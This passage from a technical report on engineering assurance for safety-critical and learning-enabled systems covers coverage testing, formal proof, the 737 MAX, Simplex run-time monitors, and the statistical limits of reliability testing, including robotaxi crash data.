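| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and the outcome changes. Tests 1 and 3 do the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C. If the programmer forgot to check the doors, test 2 would fail. If the programmer left out the operator's button, test 4 would fail. Writing "and" instead of "or" between B and C would make test 1 fail. Statement coverage is much weaker, because test 1 alone could run every statement and would pass even if the code didn't check the doors.

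Tests can achieve full coverage and still miss an error. Suppose the programmer misplaces the brackets and writes (A and B) or C. All four tests still pass and achieve full coverage, but the shuttle will pull away whenever the operator presses start, even if its doors are open. The testers would catch the error if test 2 used open doors, no departure time and a pressed button, and the four tests would still achieve full coverage with that change. Testers therefore have to choose their tests from the requirement, where the danger of open doors is obvious, and use coverage to find what they have missed.

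The criterion is popular with regulators because the number of tests stays manageable. A decision with n inputs needs at least n + 1 tests, whereas trying every combination takes 2ⁿ. For 36 inputs, that is a minimum of 37 tests instead of about 69 billion, which would take almost 22 years at a hundred tests a second. Decisions that large are rare, but Hayhurst and colleagues report two logical expressions with 36 or more conditions in the Level A software from five pieces of 1995 airliner equipment. About four-fifths of the expressions in that software had a single condition.

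When a coverage tool finds code that no test has exercised, engineers have to work out why. They may have forgotten a test or a requirement, or the code may be left over from an earlier version and need removing. They are not supposed to write the missing test from the code itself, because they would then tend to assume that whatever the code does is correct.

There is little public evidence on how much measuring test coverage achieves. Dupuy and Leveson (2000), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion on the HETE-2 Satellite*, examined about 6,000 lines of software that controlled a scientific satellite's orientation. They tested it against its specification, measured coverage, and added tests to fill the gaps. Much of the code that the first tests missed handled errors, such as bad sensor readings, that those tests had not simulated.

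The coverage analysis also exposed a serious mistake. An early version of the software stored the state of the satellite's solar paddles as 0 or 1. The developers later gave each of the four paddles its own digit but did not update every part of the code. Some of it still checked for the value 1, which never occurred, and so calculated the satellite's motion as though the paddles were folded. The effect was too small for the first round of tests to reveal.

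The coverage work took about 40% of the testing time. Dupuy and Leveson acknowledge that a single case is not conclusive, and companies seldom publish their own results. *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, by Hayhurst and Veerhusen, cites a survey in which many aviation developers called the requirement difficult and its cost exorbitant. Thomas doubts that the requirement is a good use of safety money, and mentions one evaluation that found no discernible difference in defects between Level A software and software at lower levels.

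Code coverage is informative about the shuttle's door rule because each condition in the code corresponds to something a person decided. A neural network's behaviour depends on its trained weights, and processing one photograph may run nearly every line of its code. Coverage would then be almost complete, although the testers would have learned almost nothing about how the network will handle the next photograph. The aviation coverage criteria were not designed for neural networks, though researchers have proposed other measures for them.

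### Proving how long code can take

A brake command must arrive on time as well as be correct. Static timing analysis calculates an upper limit on the code's running time from the finished machine code and a model of the processor. It covers every path the program could take and uses the worst case wherever the processor's behaviour is uncertain. The limit is valid if the model and the analyst's settings are right. Timing many runs can't guarantee such a limit, because the slowest run observed may not be the slowest possible.

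The limit is often pessimistic. For the operating-system kernel seL4, the longest measured delay in responding to an interrupt was 95 microseconds, while the safe estimate was 481. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, regard delays of about half a millisecond as tolerable for many time-critical systems but not for all. Designers who rely on the limit need a faster processor or a less ambitious schedule. Multi-core processors make the analysis much harder, because programs on different cores compete for the same memory.

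### Proving conventional code correct

Formal proof can cover all of a program's behaviour, whereas testing only samples it. Engineers write the specification in a mathematical language and prove that the program satisfies it, using software that checks every step of the proof. This can guard against all three of Ashmore and Sharp's failures, except that a formal specification, though unambiguous and consistent, may still be incomplete.

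seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that has full control of the hardware, so a single bug in it can damage everything else on the computer. Its developers wrote an abstract specification, a detailed design and a version in the programming language C. They proved that the design does only what the specification allows, and that the C code does only what the design allows. They completed this proof in 2009. According to Trustworthy Systems, the group responsible for the kernel, it covered 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C and ran to 200,000 lines. Later work extended the chain of proofs to the machine code, and Trustworthy Systems' *L4.Verified* lists several further types of processor.

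Klein and colleagues report that the 2014 proof still assumed the correctness of the hardware, the boot code, cache management, and some hand-written low-level code. The kernel took 2.2 person-years to write and about 20 to prove correct, including 9 spent on reusable tools. They estimate that a similar proof for a new kernel would take 6 person-years. The developers also proved that the kernel can isolate programs from one another. On a shuttle, such a kernel could prevent a faulty perception program from overwriting the brake controller's memory.

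A proof about C code may not hold for the machine code that a compiler produces from it, because compilers contain bugs, some of which silently produce wrong code from a correct program. CompCert is a compiler with a proof that its output behaves as the source code allows. The proof took 6 person-years. It does not cover the final assembly of the program, or source code with an error whose effect C leaves undefined, such as writing past the end of an array.

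CompCert has also been accepted in practice. The engine maker MTU used it to compile the control software for diesel engines that drive emergency generators in nuclear power stations. The paper *CompCert* (Kästner, Barrho and colleagues, 2018), written by a group that includes MTU engineers, the compiler's developers and its vendor, describes how MTU justified its use. MTU relied on the proof for the main translation and covered the rest with a test suite, a tool that compares the final program with the compiler's output, and another that searches the source code for undefined behavior. With its previous compiler, MTU had switched off optimizations because they were a likely source of bugs. It trusted CompCert's proof enough to switch them on, and the calculated worst-case load on the processor fell by about 28%.

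The record in aviation is less public. *Formally verified optimizing compilation in ACG-based flight control software* (Bedin França, Blazy and colleagues) evaluated CompCert for Level A software at Airbus, and CompCert's vendor, AbsInt, says Airbus uses it on undisclosed projects. Aviation's software standard has had a supplement on formal methods since 2011, so an applicant can offer a proof under existing guidance.

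### The Boeing 737 MAX

Solved problems can still cause deaths, because each method works only on the failures its users think to examine, and applying it properly takes time and money. Ashmore and Sharp also note that their three failures concern whether a program meets its user's expectations. Whether those expectations make the system safe is a separate question that depends on the hazard analysis.

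The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added a function called MCAS, which automatically moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. MCAS was conventional software that followed fixed rules and did no learning. Each time it activated, it measured the nose's angle to the airflow with only one sensor, although the aircraft had two.

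Boeing first designed MCAS to move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees, and only when two kinds of measurement indicated an extreme manoeuvre. During development it extended the function to lower speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped the second measurement. It rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as major, two classes below catastrophic, so the ban on single failures with catastrophic effects did not apply. The rating assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. Boeing tested that assumption in a simulator, but the US National Transportation Safety Board later found that the tests had not included a faulty sensor and the confusing warnings it would set off. The pilots' manuals did not describe MCAS.

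On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down and the pilots brought it back up each time, until the aircraft crashed into the sea. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed after another false reading. The two accidents killed 346 people.

As far as is known, MCAS did what Boeing had specified, so better testing against its requirements would not have helped. A fault tree that treated repeated activation as catastrophic would have identified the reliance on a single sensor. The fix was also conventional. MCAS now compares both sensors, acts only once each time the nose rises too far, and cannot overpower the pilots. There was also a case of missing behaviour. An alert was supposed to warn the crew when the two sensors disagreed, but it did not work on most of the aircraft because the software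 had wrongly tied it to an optional display. Boeing's engineers discovered this in 2017 and postponed the correction to a later update.

Nobody has a reliable method for predicting how a startled crew will respond to several warnings at once, but the designers could have used decades-old methods to make the aircraft much less dependent on that response.

### The parts of a driverless shuttle

McDermid and colleagues divide an autonomous system's work into sensing, understanding, deciding and acting, and note that developers can use conventional parts, learned parts or both. The table applies this to the shuttle. Most of the table would be the same for a delivery drone, with motors and rotors in place of brakes.

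| Part | Typical failure | Established method | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake actuation | A valve sticks or a circuit leaks | Fault tree, failure modes analysis, duplicate circuits | Yes |
| Power | A supply fails | Known failure rates, separate supplies | Yes |
| Communications | Messages are lost, late or garbled | Error-detecting codes, time limits, a second link | Yes, for detecting the failure |
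| Conventional control code | A coding mistake, or a late command | Requirements-based tests, coverage, timing analysis, proof | Yes |
| Operating system and compiler | A bug corrupts correct code | Qualification, testing, proof | Yes |
| Cameras and other sensors | The unit breaks | Self-tests, duplicate units | Yes |
| Cameras and other sensors | Low sun or rain hides a pedestrian | Tests in known conditions | Partly |
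| Perception network | The network misses a pedestrian in a clear picture | None that assessors generally accept | No |
| Planner that chooses the manoeuvre | A coding mistake | The same as for control code | Yes |
| Planner that chooses the manoeuvre | A correctly coded choice proves dangerous | None that covers open roads | No |

Losing a radio link is a conventional failure, but McDermid and colleagues note that it may become harder to manage when nobody is on board. A shuttle that loses contact can usually pull over and stop, while a drone has to keep flying until it finds somewhere to land. If the drone uses a camera and a neural network to choose the place, its response to a conventional failure depends on a learned component.

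## Surrounding a learned component with conventional safeguards

No established method covers the shuttle's perception network or its choice of manoeuvres on open roads. Engineers can still use such parts in a safe system if conventional parts prevent them from doing harm. For example, a garage door with an erratic learned controller could be safe as long as a pressure strip of proven design reverses the door whenever it touches something. Engineers call this run-time assurance because the protection acts while the system runs, whereas reviews and tests happen beforehand.

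### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture. Karsai, in *Autonomy and Safe Artificial Intelligence*, calls it an old idea and cites a 1996 report from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the architecture was originally meant to let engineers test new, complex controllers safely on critical equipment and update control software while the equipment was running. On the shuttle, the design would have four parts.

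- The complex controller normally drives. It can be a neural network, and nobody has to show that it is safe.
- The backup controller is simple enough to assure with established methods. Here it only brakes in a straight line until the shuttle stops.
- The monitor checks several times a second whether the shuttle would remain safe if the complex controller's next command took effect.
- The switch passes one controller's commands to the brakes and steering.

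At each check, the monitor reads the shuttle's speed and its distance from the nearest obstacle. It predicts what both will be at the next check and calculates whether the backup could still stop the shuttle in time if it took over then. If so, the complex controller keeps control; otherwise, the backup takes over immediately.

The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still keep the system safe. A shuttle travelling at 15 m/s cannot stop in time if it is 10 m from a wall. Engineers therefore work out in advance the set of states from which the backup can always keep the shuttle safe, and the monitor keeps the shuttle inside that set.

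The shuttle starts inside the set. At every check, either the shuttle will still be inside the set at the next check, or the backup takes over while the shuttle is inside. The shuttle therefore never reaches a state that the backup cannot handle. This safety argument does not depend on how the complex controller chooses its commands, so developers can retrain the network without redoing the argument.

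*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the guarantee holds only if the backup and the monitor run correctly in every cycle. If the operating system crashes and stops them, the shuttle has no protection. Developers can run the backup and monitor on a separate computer, or use a kernel such as seL4 to isolate them from the network's software.

The monitor also needs a rule for returning control. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the complex controller resumes once the system is safe and stable. Designers usually add a margin, because a shuttle that returned control as soon as it was back inside the limit might switch back and forth between controllers several times a second.

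### A worked stopping distance

Suppose the shuttle travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and brakes at 5 m/s², and the monitor checks every 0.2 seconds. The braking distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration:

15² ÷ (2 × 5) = 22.5 m

The shuttle also travels 15 × 0.2 = 3 m between checks. The monitor must therefore switch at the first check that finds an obstacle within 3 + 22.5 = 25.5 m. With a limit of 24 m, a check at 24.1 m would let the shuttle continue. At the next check only 21.1 m would remain, which is 1.4 m too little.

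The 25.5 m figure assumes a dry road, brakes that act instantly, a constant speed between checks and a stationary obstacle. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | Smallest safe limit |
|---|---|
| None | 25.5 m |
| The complex controller accelerates at 2 m/s² until the next check | 26.8 m |
| The brakes take 0.3 seconds to act | 30.0 m |
| A wet road reduces braking to 3 m/s² | 40.5 m |
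| The obstacle approaches at 5 m/s | 41.5 m |

An assessor can check this arithmetic, and engineers can measure the brakes' delay and their performance on a wet road. Established methods can therefore justify the limit. They can justify the whole safeguard only if the shuttle also has a trustworthy way to measure its distance from the obstacle.

### When the backup is not simple

Braking in a straight line may be the wrong response on a busy road, where the shuttle might have to steer onto the verge first. A backup that can steer as well as brake is harder to verify. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes two approaches. One puts most of the verification effort into the backup, the monitor and the switching logic. The other assumes nothing about the backup, and the system computes safe trajectories while it runs and keeps the latest one ready.

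*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a version of the Simplex architecture in which checks during operation replace the need to prove the backup safe in advance. On the shuttle, an unverified planner would keep proposing ways to reach the verge and stop. The monitor would let the complex controller continue only after checking one of these plans to the end and finding it safe. If a plan failed the check, the shuttle would follow the last one that passed, so a poor planner would cause extra stops instead of crashes.

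Mehmood and colleagues proved that their architecture is safe. In one of their case studies, neural networks controlled a group of F-16 aircraft, and the architecture prevented collisions even though the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands. This was a research exercise, not a system in service. The proof makes safety depend on the run-time check, which needs an accurate model of the vehicle and everything around it.

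Designers can also make the intervention gentler. Simplex replaces one controller's commands with another's all at once, while other safety filters adjust the complex controller's command gradually, so a shuttle might only slow down where Simplex would make it stop.

### Safeguards in service

Railways have long used a similar calculation. Automatic train protection compares a train's speed with its distance from the next stop signal and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't brake in time. Equipment on the track and the train supplies the distance, so the safeguard doesn't need to recognise anything.

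The US Air Force uses automatic ground-collision avoidance on its F-16 fighters. The system predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the pilot is about to run out of time to avoid the ground, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and then returns control. The Air Force credits it with saving pilots who had passed out or become disoriented. This is good evidence that a late, automatic takeover can work in service, but only indirect evidence about learned controllers, because the complex controller here is a human pilot and the hazard is stationary.

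The standards body ASTM International publishes a standard for this approach, F3269. The first edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2017), covered only unmanned aircraft. It set out design and test practices for showing an aviation authority that run-time assurance keeps a drone's flight acceptably safe. *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) extended the scope to aircraft systems in general. It presents run-time assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance for functions that are complex or have not been assured. ASTM still listed this edition as active in March 2026.

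F3269 gives applicants a recognised way to structure their evidence, but the aviation authority must still be satisfied with the particular aircraft before approving it.

### Where the safeguard breaks down

A guard is unreliable if its information is wrong or incomplete. Suppose the shuttle's monitor gets its distances from the same neural network that the complex controller uses to find pedestrians. If the network misses a pedestrian, the complex controller drives on, and the monitor does not intervene because it has received no distance for that pedestrian, even though its calculation of 25.5 m is still correct.

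A separate sensor, such as a laser scanner, helps because it can measure the distance to a solid object without identifying it, and conventional software can process the measurements. But fog could blind both the scanner and the learned component's own sensor, just as a shared electrical supply could disable both brake circuits. In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) therefore advise developers not to assume that parts fail independently, and to estimate from experiments, where possible, how often they fail together.

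Even a monitor with perfect information needs a safe fallback, and the medical-imaging device has none. A conventional guard could reject a blank image or one from an unapproved scanner. It could not check whether *All-Clear* was the right answer for a readable image, because that would require diagnosing the patient. Checking the diagnosis is about as hard as making it, whereas the shuttle's monitor only has to check that there is room to stop, which takes much less skill than driving through traffic. The hospital could send doubtful cases to a radiologist, but it would then need a way to identify them, which is a separate problem of recognising unfamiliar inputs.

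A more cautious monitor also restricts the shuttle's speed. If the monitor has to assume that a pedestrian on the kerb 10 m ahead might step into the road, the shuttle could go no faster than about 33 km/h on a dry road, or about 26 km/h on the wet road in the table, with the same brakes and checking interval. Alexander and colleagues expect it to be difficult for a monitor to provide strong guarantees about an autonomous system's behaviour while leaving the system enough freedom.

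False alarms are another drawback. A monitor that checks for obstacles five times a second makes 18,000 checks an hour. If it wrongly detected an obstacle in one check out of 10,000, it would cause nearly two emergency stops an hour. Each stop could throw a standing passenger to the floor or cause the vehicle behind to hit the shuttle. Designers can make the monitor less sensitive to reduce false alarms, but it may then miss real obstacles.

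### Guarding learned parts or assuring them

These difficulties are central to a dispute about where developers should direct their effort. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that developers should trust learned parts as little as possible and guard them with layers of simpler systems, including highly assured conventional ones where possible. The opposing view is that developers must assure the learned parts themselves.

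The best argument for guards is that engineers understand them. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, point out that assessors can trust conventional software because its developers know exactly how it works. Nobody knows exactly how a trained network works, and they do not think testing can make up for that. They think trying to make the network itself trustworthy typically yields "little credible assurance".

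A guard also lowers the reliability the network needs. Suppose the network gives a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours, and the guard misses one in every 10,000 of those commands. A dangerous command then gets through about once in ten million hours. This calculation is wrong if the guard tends to fail in the same situations as the network.

The best argument on the other side is that many guards need information that only a learned component can supply. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this. They note that a guard needs only a drone's position to keep it inside a geofence, a boundary drawn on a map, whereas a guard on a self-driving car needs the positions of other road users, which are hard to determine without machine learning. They therefore regard the two views as ends of a spectrum and think both are necessary. Where a guard needs learned perception, they look for ways to limit the trust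 placed in that perception, such as using different kinds of perception together or dividing the operational design domain into small, simpler parts.

Assuring the network would also help where a guard can't, because a guard can block a bad command but can't supply the correct diagnosis. Alexander and colleagues think that vehicles, especially those with many passengers, will require much more confidence than a medical device whose worst single failure kills one patient. They doubt that statistical testing can provide it, because it would need so much data, and look to techniques that analyse the network itself. But Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues warn that some learned components, such as those for vision, may be impossible to verify against the properties that matter for a vehicle's safety. They recommend both monitors and research on networks that are easier to verify.

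Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) combined the two approaches in safety-case templates they wrote for the British defence laboratory Dstl. One template is for a monitor with separate guards for the environment, the system's health and its behaviour. Another is for a learned sensor, and further guidance covers how the sensor and monitor perform together.

By 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby were stating their position more sharply, as a preference for the "safe use of AI" over "safe AI". They still allow a guard to use machine learning if the guard differs enough from the part it guards, and they call for research on learned checkers that are "demonstrably more reliable" than the systems they monitor. Demonstrating this would mean assuring a learned component, as the opposing view requires. That may still be a smaller task than assuring the whole driving system, because the checker might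 only need to detect whether the lane is clear, without recognising everyone on the street or predicting what they will do.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) reports that experts at a meeting in Shonan, Japan, recommended run-time safeguards as a complement to design-time assurance, especially while complete verification of realistic learned systems is not yet possible. The paper itself proposes keeping testing and verification and adding a Simplex layer that lets the learned controller operate the system only while the assumptions behind its safety hold.

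*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the architecture to perception and lets the learned and safety-related parts cooperate. Earlier researchers had let the safe controller send limited information to the complex one, to avoid unnecessary takeovers. If the learned part also sends information to the safety-related part, the safety argument is no longer independent of the learned part, and developers have to show that errors in the learned part cannot cause errors in the safety-related one.

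For now, the case for guards is stronger wherever checking a command is much easier than choosing one, because assessors can already judge the evidence for a conventional guard. Where checking is not much easier, both approaches need a method for assuring learned components, and none exists yet.

### Which class the problem belongs to

The answer depends on what the guard has to know and on whether the system has a safe fallback.

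| System | What the guard has to know | Fallback | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone over an empty field | Its position and a fixed boundary | Land at once | Solved |
| Fighter flying near the ground | Its path and the height of the terrain | Pull up | Solved |
| Shuttle on a fenced route | The distance to any solid object | Brake to a stop | Solved, if tests of the ranging sensor cover the route's conditions |
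| Shuttle on a city street | Who is about to enter its path | Brake, which may itself be dangerous | Specific to autonomy |
| Medical-imaging device | The correct diagnosis | None | Specific to autonomy |

"Solved" here applies only to the hazard the guard covers. The geofence keeps the drone over the field but does not stop it from hitting a bird.

The problems in the city street and scan examples are specific to autonomy, because replacing the system with a licensed driver or a qualified radiologist would remove them. The lack of a safe fallback is older than autonomy, since an airliner cannot stop in mid-air either. Aircraft engineers can address it by duplicating the computers that control the elevators, but three copies of the same neural network would all misread any scan that one of them misread.

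## Showing very low failure rates by testing and operation

No guard can check the imaging device's diagnoses, so the hospital might try to show that the network itself is rarely wrong by running it on many scans and counting the errors. The number of scans it needs depends on the error rate it has to rule out, and the same arithmetic applies to a neural network, an elevator computer or a fleet of cars. Engineers had worked out the implications for conventional software long before driverless taxis entered commercial service.

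### How long a test has to be

Suppose the device is wrong on a fraction p of scans. The chance that it gets n scans in a row right is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. The hospital wants a test that a device with an unacceptable p would probably fail. If it wants confidence C, the chance of such a device passing must be no more than 1 − C, which gives

n = −ln(1 − C) ÷ p

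For 95% confidence, a failure-free test must last about three times the average time between failures at the rate it is meant to rule out, because −ln(0.05) is about 3.

| System | Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free test at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Medical-imaging device | One wrong answer in 1,000 scans | About 3,000 scans |
| Driverless car | 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | About 275 million miles |
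| Elevator computer | One failure in a billion hours | About 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years |

A hospital could collect 3,000 scans, but someone would have to establish the right answer for each one. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, gives the figure for the car, based on the US rate for human drivers of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover the required 275 million miles. Even then, the test would show only that the cars are no deadlier than the average driver. Measuring their death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

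The formula assumes that the test cases are a fair sample of real use, that the system stays the same throughout, and that someone notices every failure. It also assumes that the test produces no failures. One wrong answer raises the hospital's requirement from 3,000 scans to about 4,700, and two raise it to about 6,300. The 95% confidence means that a device exactly at the limit would pass the test one time in twenty, not that the device has a 95% probability of being good enough.

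### Why testing cannot reach the highest levels

Two papers from 1993 examined whether any cleverer use of test results could avoid the 340,000 years, and both concluded that it could not. They were *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli (1993) at NASA, and *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, by Littlewood and Strigini (1993) at European universities and research institutes.

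Testing many copies at once shortens the test, but not by enough. Butler and Finelli consider a flight system that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions. At that rate, one copy would run for about 1.14 million years, on average, before its first failure. With ten thousand copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to appear, and testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

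Running tests faster than real time helps with systems that receive inputs infrequently. If a program receives one input a day and testers can try each input in a tenth of a second, they need only about 1.3 years to reach the same level. But a flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, and its designers usually choose hardware with little spare capacity, so the tests can't run much faster than real time.

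Developers might instead extrapolate from the faults they have already fixed. In one set of experimental data that Butler and Finelli use, a program's chance of failing on an input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to less than 0.001 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required level after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

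Littlewood and Strigini explain that the returns diminish because faults that cause frequent failures show up early and get fixed. The remaining faults rarely cause failures, so fixing each one makes less difference. In one command-and-control system they cite, the average time between failures grew less than fourfold while the total testing time grew almost twelvefold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

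A run without failures also supports a weaker prediction than people tend to expect. An observer who starts with no opinion about a program, and then watches it run for t₀ hours without failing, should give it this chance of surviving another t hours:

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the program has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours requires a billion hours of failure-free testing. The observer could also use other evidence, such as the developer's record, but Littlewood and Strigini show that this is weak too. If a developer's last ten products all met their targets, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will is 11 in 12, which is too low for flight.

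They accept that some products reach very high reliability, as records from large numbers of copies in service show, but argue that nobody can know this in advance. Even a long record does not rule out rare faults. In June 2020, all three primary flight-control computers on an Airbus A330 failed almost simultaneously as it touched down at Taipei. The crew lost the ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes, and stopped the aircraft about 30 feet from the end of the runway. According to *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023), the software had supported more than 8.7 million flight cycles without another known case.

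Regulators have dealt with the gap in different ways. Under British nuclear guidelines, assessors could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so designers had to add separate protection. Aviation regulators kept the figure of one failure in a billion hours for the aircraft's systems and rely on development assurance for the software. *Design for Validation* records that when Britain's Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320, its head of avionics admitted that the authority could not fully verify the software. IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest integrity level, but *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard also recognises that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

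### Why the failure rates of separate programs cannot be multiplied

In N-version programming, separately written programs vote on each answer. Testers could calculate the group's very low failure rate by measuring each program's modest rate and multiplying these rates, instead of testing for it directly, but only if the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson's experiment undermined that assumption.

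In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986), 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and then ran on a million more. Knight and Leveson compared each program's 241 outputs per test with those of a trusted reference program.

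Six of the 27 programs never failed, and each of the others was right on more than 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the failures had been independent, there would have been only about 127 such tests, according to a calculation in the Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two tests, eight programs failed.

Some of the shared mistakes were easy to understand. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by testing whether the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of these cases. Students at different universities made the same mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini offer a general reason, which is that some inputs are harder than others. If one program gets an input wrong, that input is probably hard, so another program is more likely to get it wrong too.

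Knight and Leveson caution that they studied one small application and that most of their programmers had little professional experience. Their result shows that independence cannot be assumed, but it does not show that separate versions are useless. A recent repeat of the experiment supports both points. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to AI coding agents and tested the 48 programs that passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, against about 115 expected if failures were independent. When every possible group of three programs voted, the average number of failures fell by about two-thirds, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. That reduction is useful but far smaller than it would be if the programs failed independently.

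Testing cannot justify multiplying the failure probabilities either. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each program fails once in 100,000 hours, but shared mistakes make two fail together once in ten million hours, hundreds of times as often as independence predicts. A century of testing would probably produce no joint failure, and the testers would wrongly conclude that the programs were independent.

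### Ways to shorten the test

Later researchers have tried to draw stronger conclusions from each mile or hour of testing by adding information from other sources. Each method replaces some of the testing with an assumption.

Conservative Bayesian inference adds what engineers already know. Ordinary Bayesian inference starts with a probability for every possible failure rate and revises these probabilities as results come in. Engineers can seldom justify so detailed a starting point. The conservative version asks them for one limited statement, such as "we are 90% sure that the failure rate is at most ε". Many sets of starting probabilities fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer. If the engineers' starting confidence is θ, then after n miles without a failure their confidence that the rate is no higher than p is at least

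θe^(−εn) ÷ [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)]

If the engineers are 90% sure that their car's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate, they need about 76 million miles without a death to be 95% sure that the car is no deadlier than a human driver, instead of the 275 million that the simple formula requires. If they are only 80% sure, they need about 159 million miles. If they are 50% sure, they need 300 million, which is more than the simple formula requires. This is because the calculation assumes the worst case, in which the other 50% falls on rates only just worse than a human's, which are the hardest to rule out by driving.

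The method is therefore only as reliable as the 90% figure, which has to come from evidence other than the miles. For a conventional program, it might come from proofs and reviews. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, propose a source for learned components. They estimate how often the component will receive each kind of input in use, test how stable its answers are when inputs of that kind change slightly, and combine the two into an overall error rate. They note that testing against a profile of expected use is well established for conventional software but still at an early stage for learned components.

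Importance sampling reduces the amount of uneventful driving in a test by simulating dangerous situations more often than they occur on real roads. Suppose another car cuts in dangerously once in 100,000 miles. A simulator can stage a dangerous cut-in on every run. If the simulated car crashes in one cut-in out of 1,000, engineers multiply the two rates and estimate one such crash in 100 million miles. The full method does this for all the simulated situations, weighting each result by how often the situation occurs on real roads divided by how often the simulator produces it. A few thousand runs could replace hundreds of millions of miles. But the estimate depends on knowing how often each situation really occurs and on having a simulator that reproduces both the other driver and what the car's sensors would detect. It also leaves out crashes in any situation that nobody put into the simulator.

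Less severe events can also stand in for deaths. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Bishop (2016) suggested counting crashes. He read from RAND's graph that about a million miles, or 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each, would be enough to compare crash rates at 95% confidence. He expected the comparison to carry over to deaths because driverless cars will still have the seat belts and air bags that stop most crashes from becoming fatal. This assumes that a driverless car's crashes are about as deadly as a human driver's. A car that avoided nearly all minor crashes but occasionally failed to see a pedestrian when driving fast would look much safer judged by crashes than by deaths.

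### What robotaxi mileage supports

In 2016, Paddock said that even ten million miles of driving would not be enough to draw statistical conclusions about safety (*New Testing Methods Urged for Self Driving Cars*, Automotive Fleet). Robotaxis, which carry paying passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, have since driven far more than that.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon et al., 2025) is the most detailed comparison. It covers the driverless miles of Waymo, the largest American operator, through January 2025, and compares them with human crash rates for the same kinds of vehicle and road in the same places. Waymo had 85% fewer crashes per mile with a suspected serious injury or a death, but the 95% interval is wide (39% to 99%) because there were so few of these crashes. In collisions between vehicles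 at intersections, crashes with any reported injury were 96% less frequent (87% to 99%), and crashes that set off an air bag were 91% less frequent (76% to 98%). None of the eleven crash types was significantly more frequent for Waymo than for human drivers.

These differences are too large to be due to chance, and they support the claim that Waymo's cars had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the streets where they drove. But the comparison has weaknesses. Waymo employees wrote the paper, and Waymo supplied the mileage. Human drivers do not report every minor crash, so the human baseline for minor crashes depends on an estimate of how many go unreported. The human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so the result does not show how the cars compare with a sober, attentive driver in a new car. The miles also come from a few cities with little snow.

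Supporting claims about deaths takes much more driving. Waymo reported 127 million driverless miles through the end of September 2025. At the national rate for human drivers, that distance would produce about 1.4 deaths, so a fleet no safer than the average driver would have had about a one in four chance of causing none. The national rate is also a poor baseline because it includes fast rural roads.

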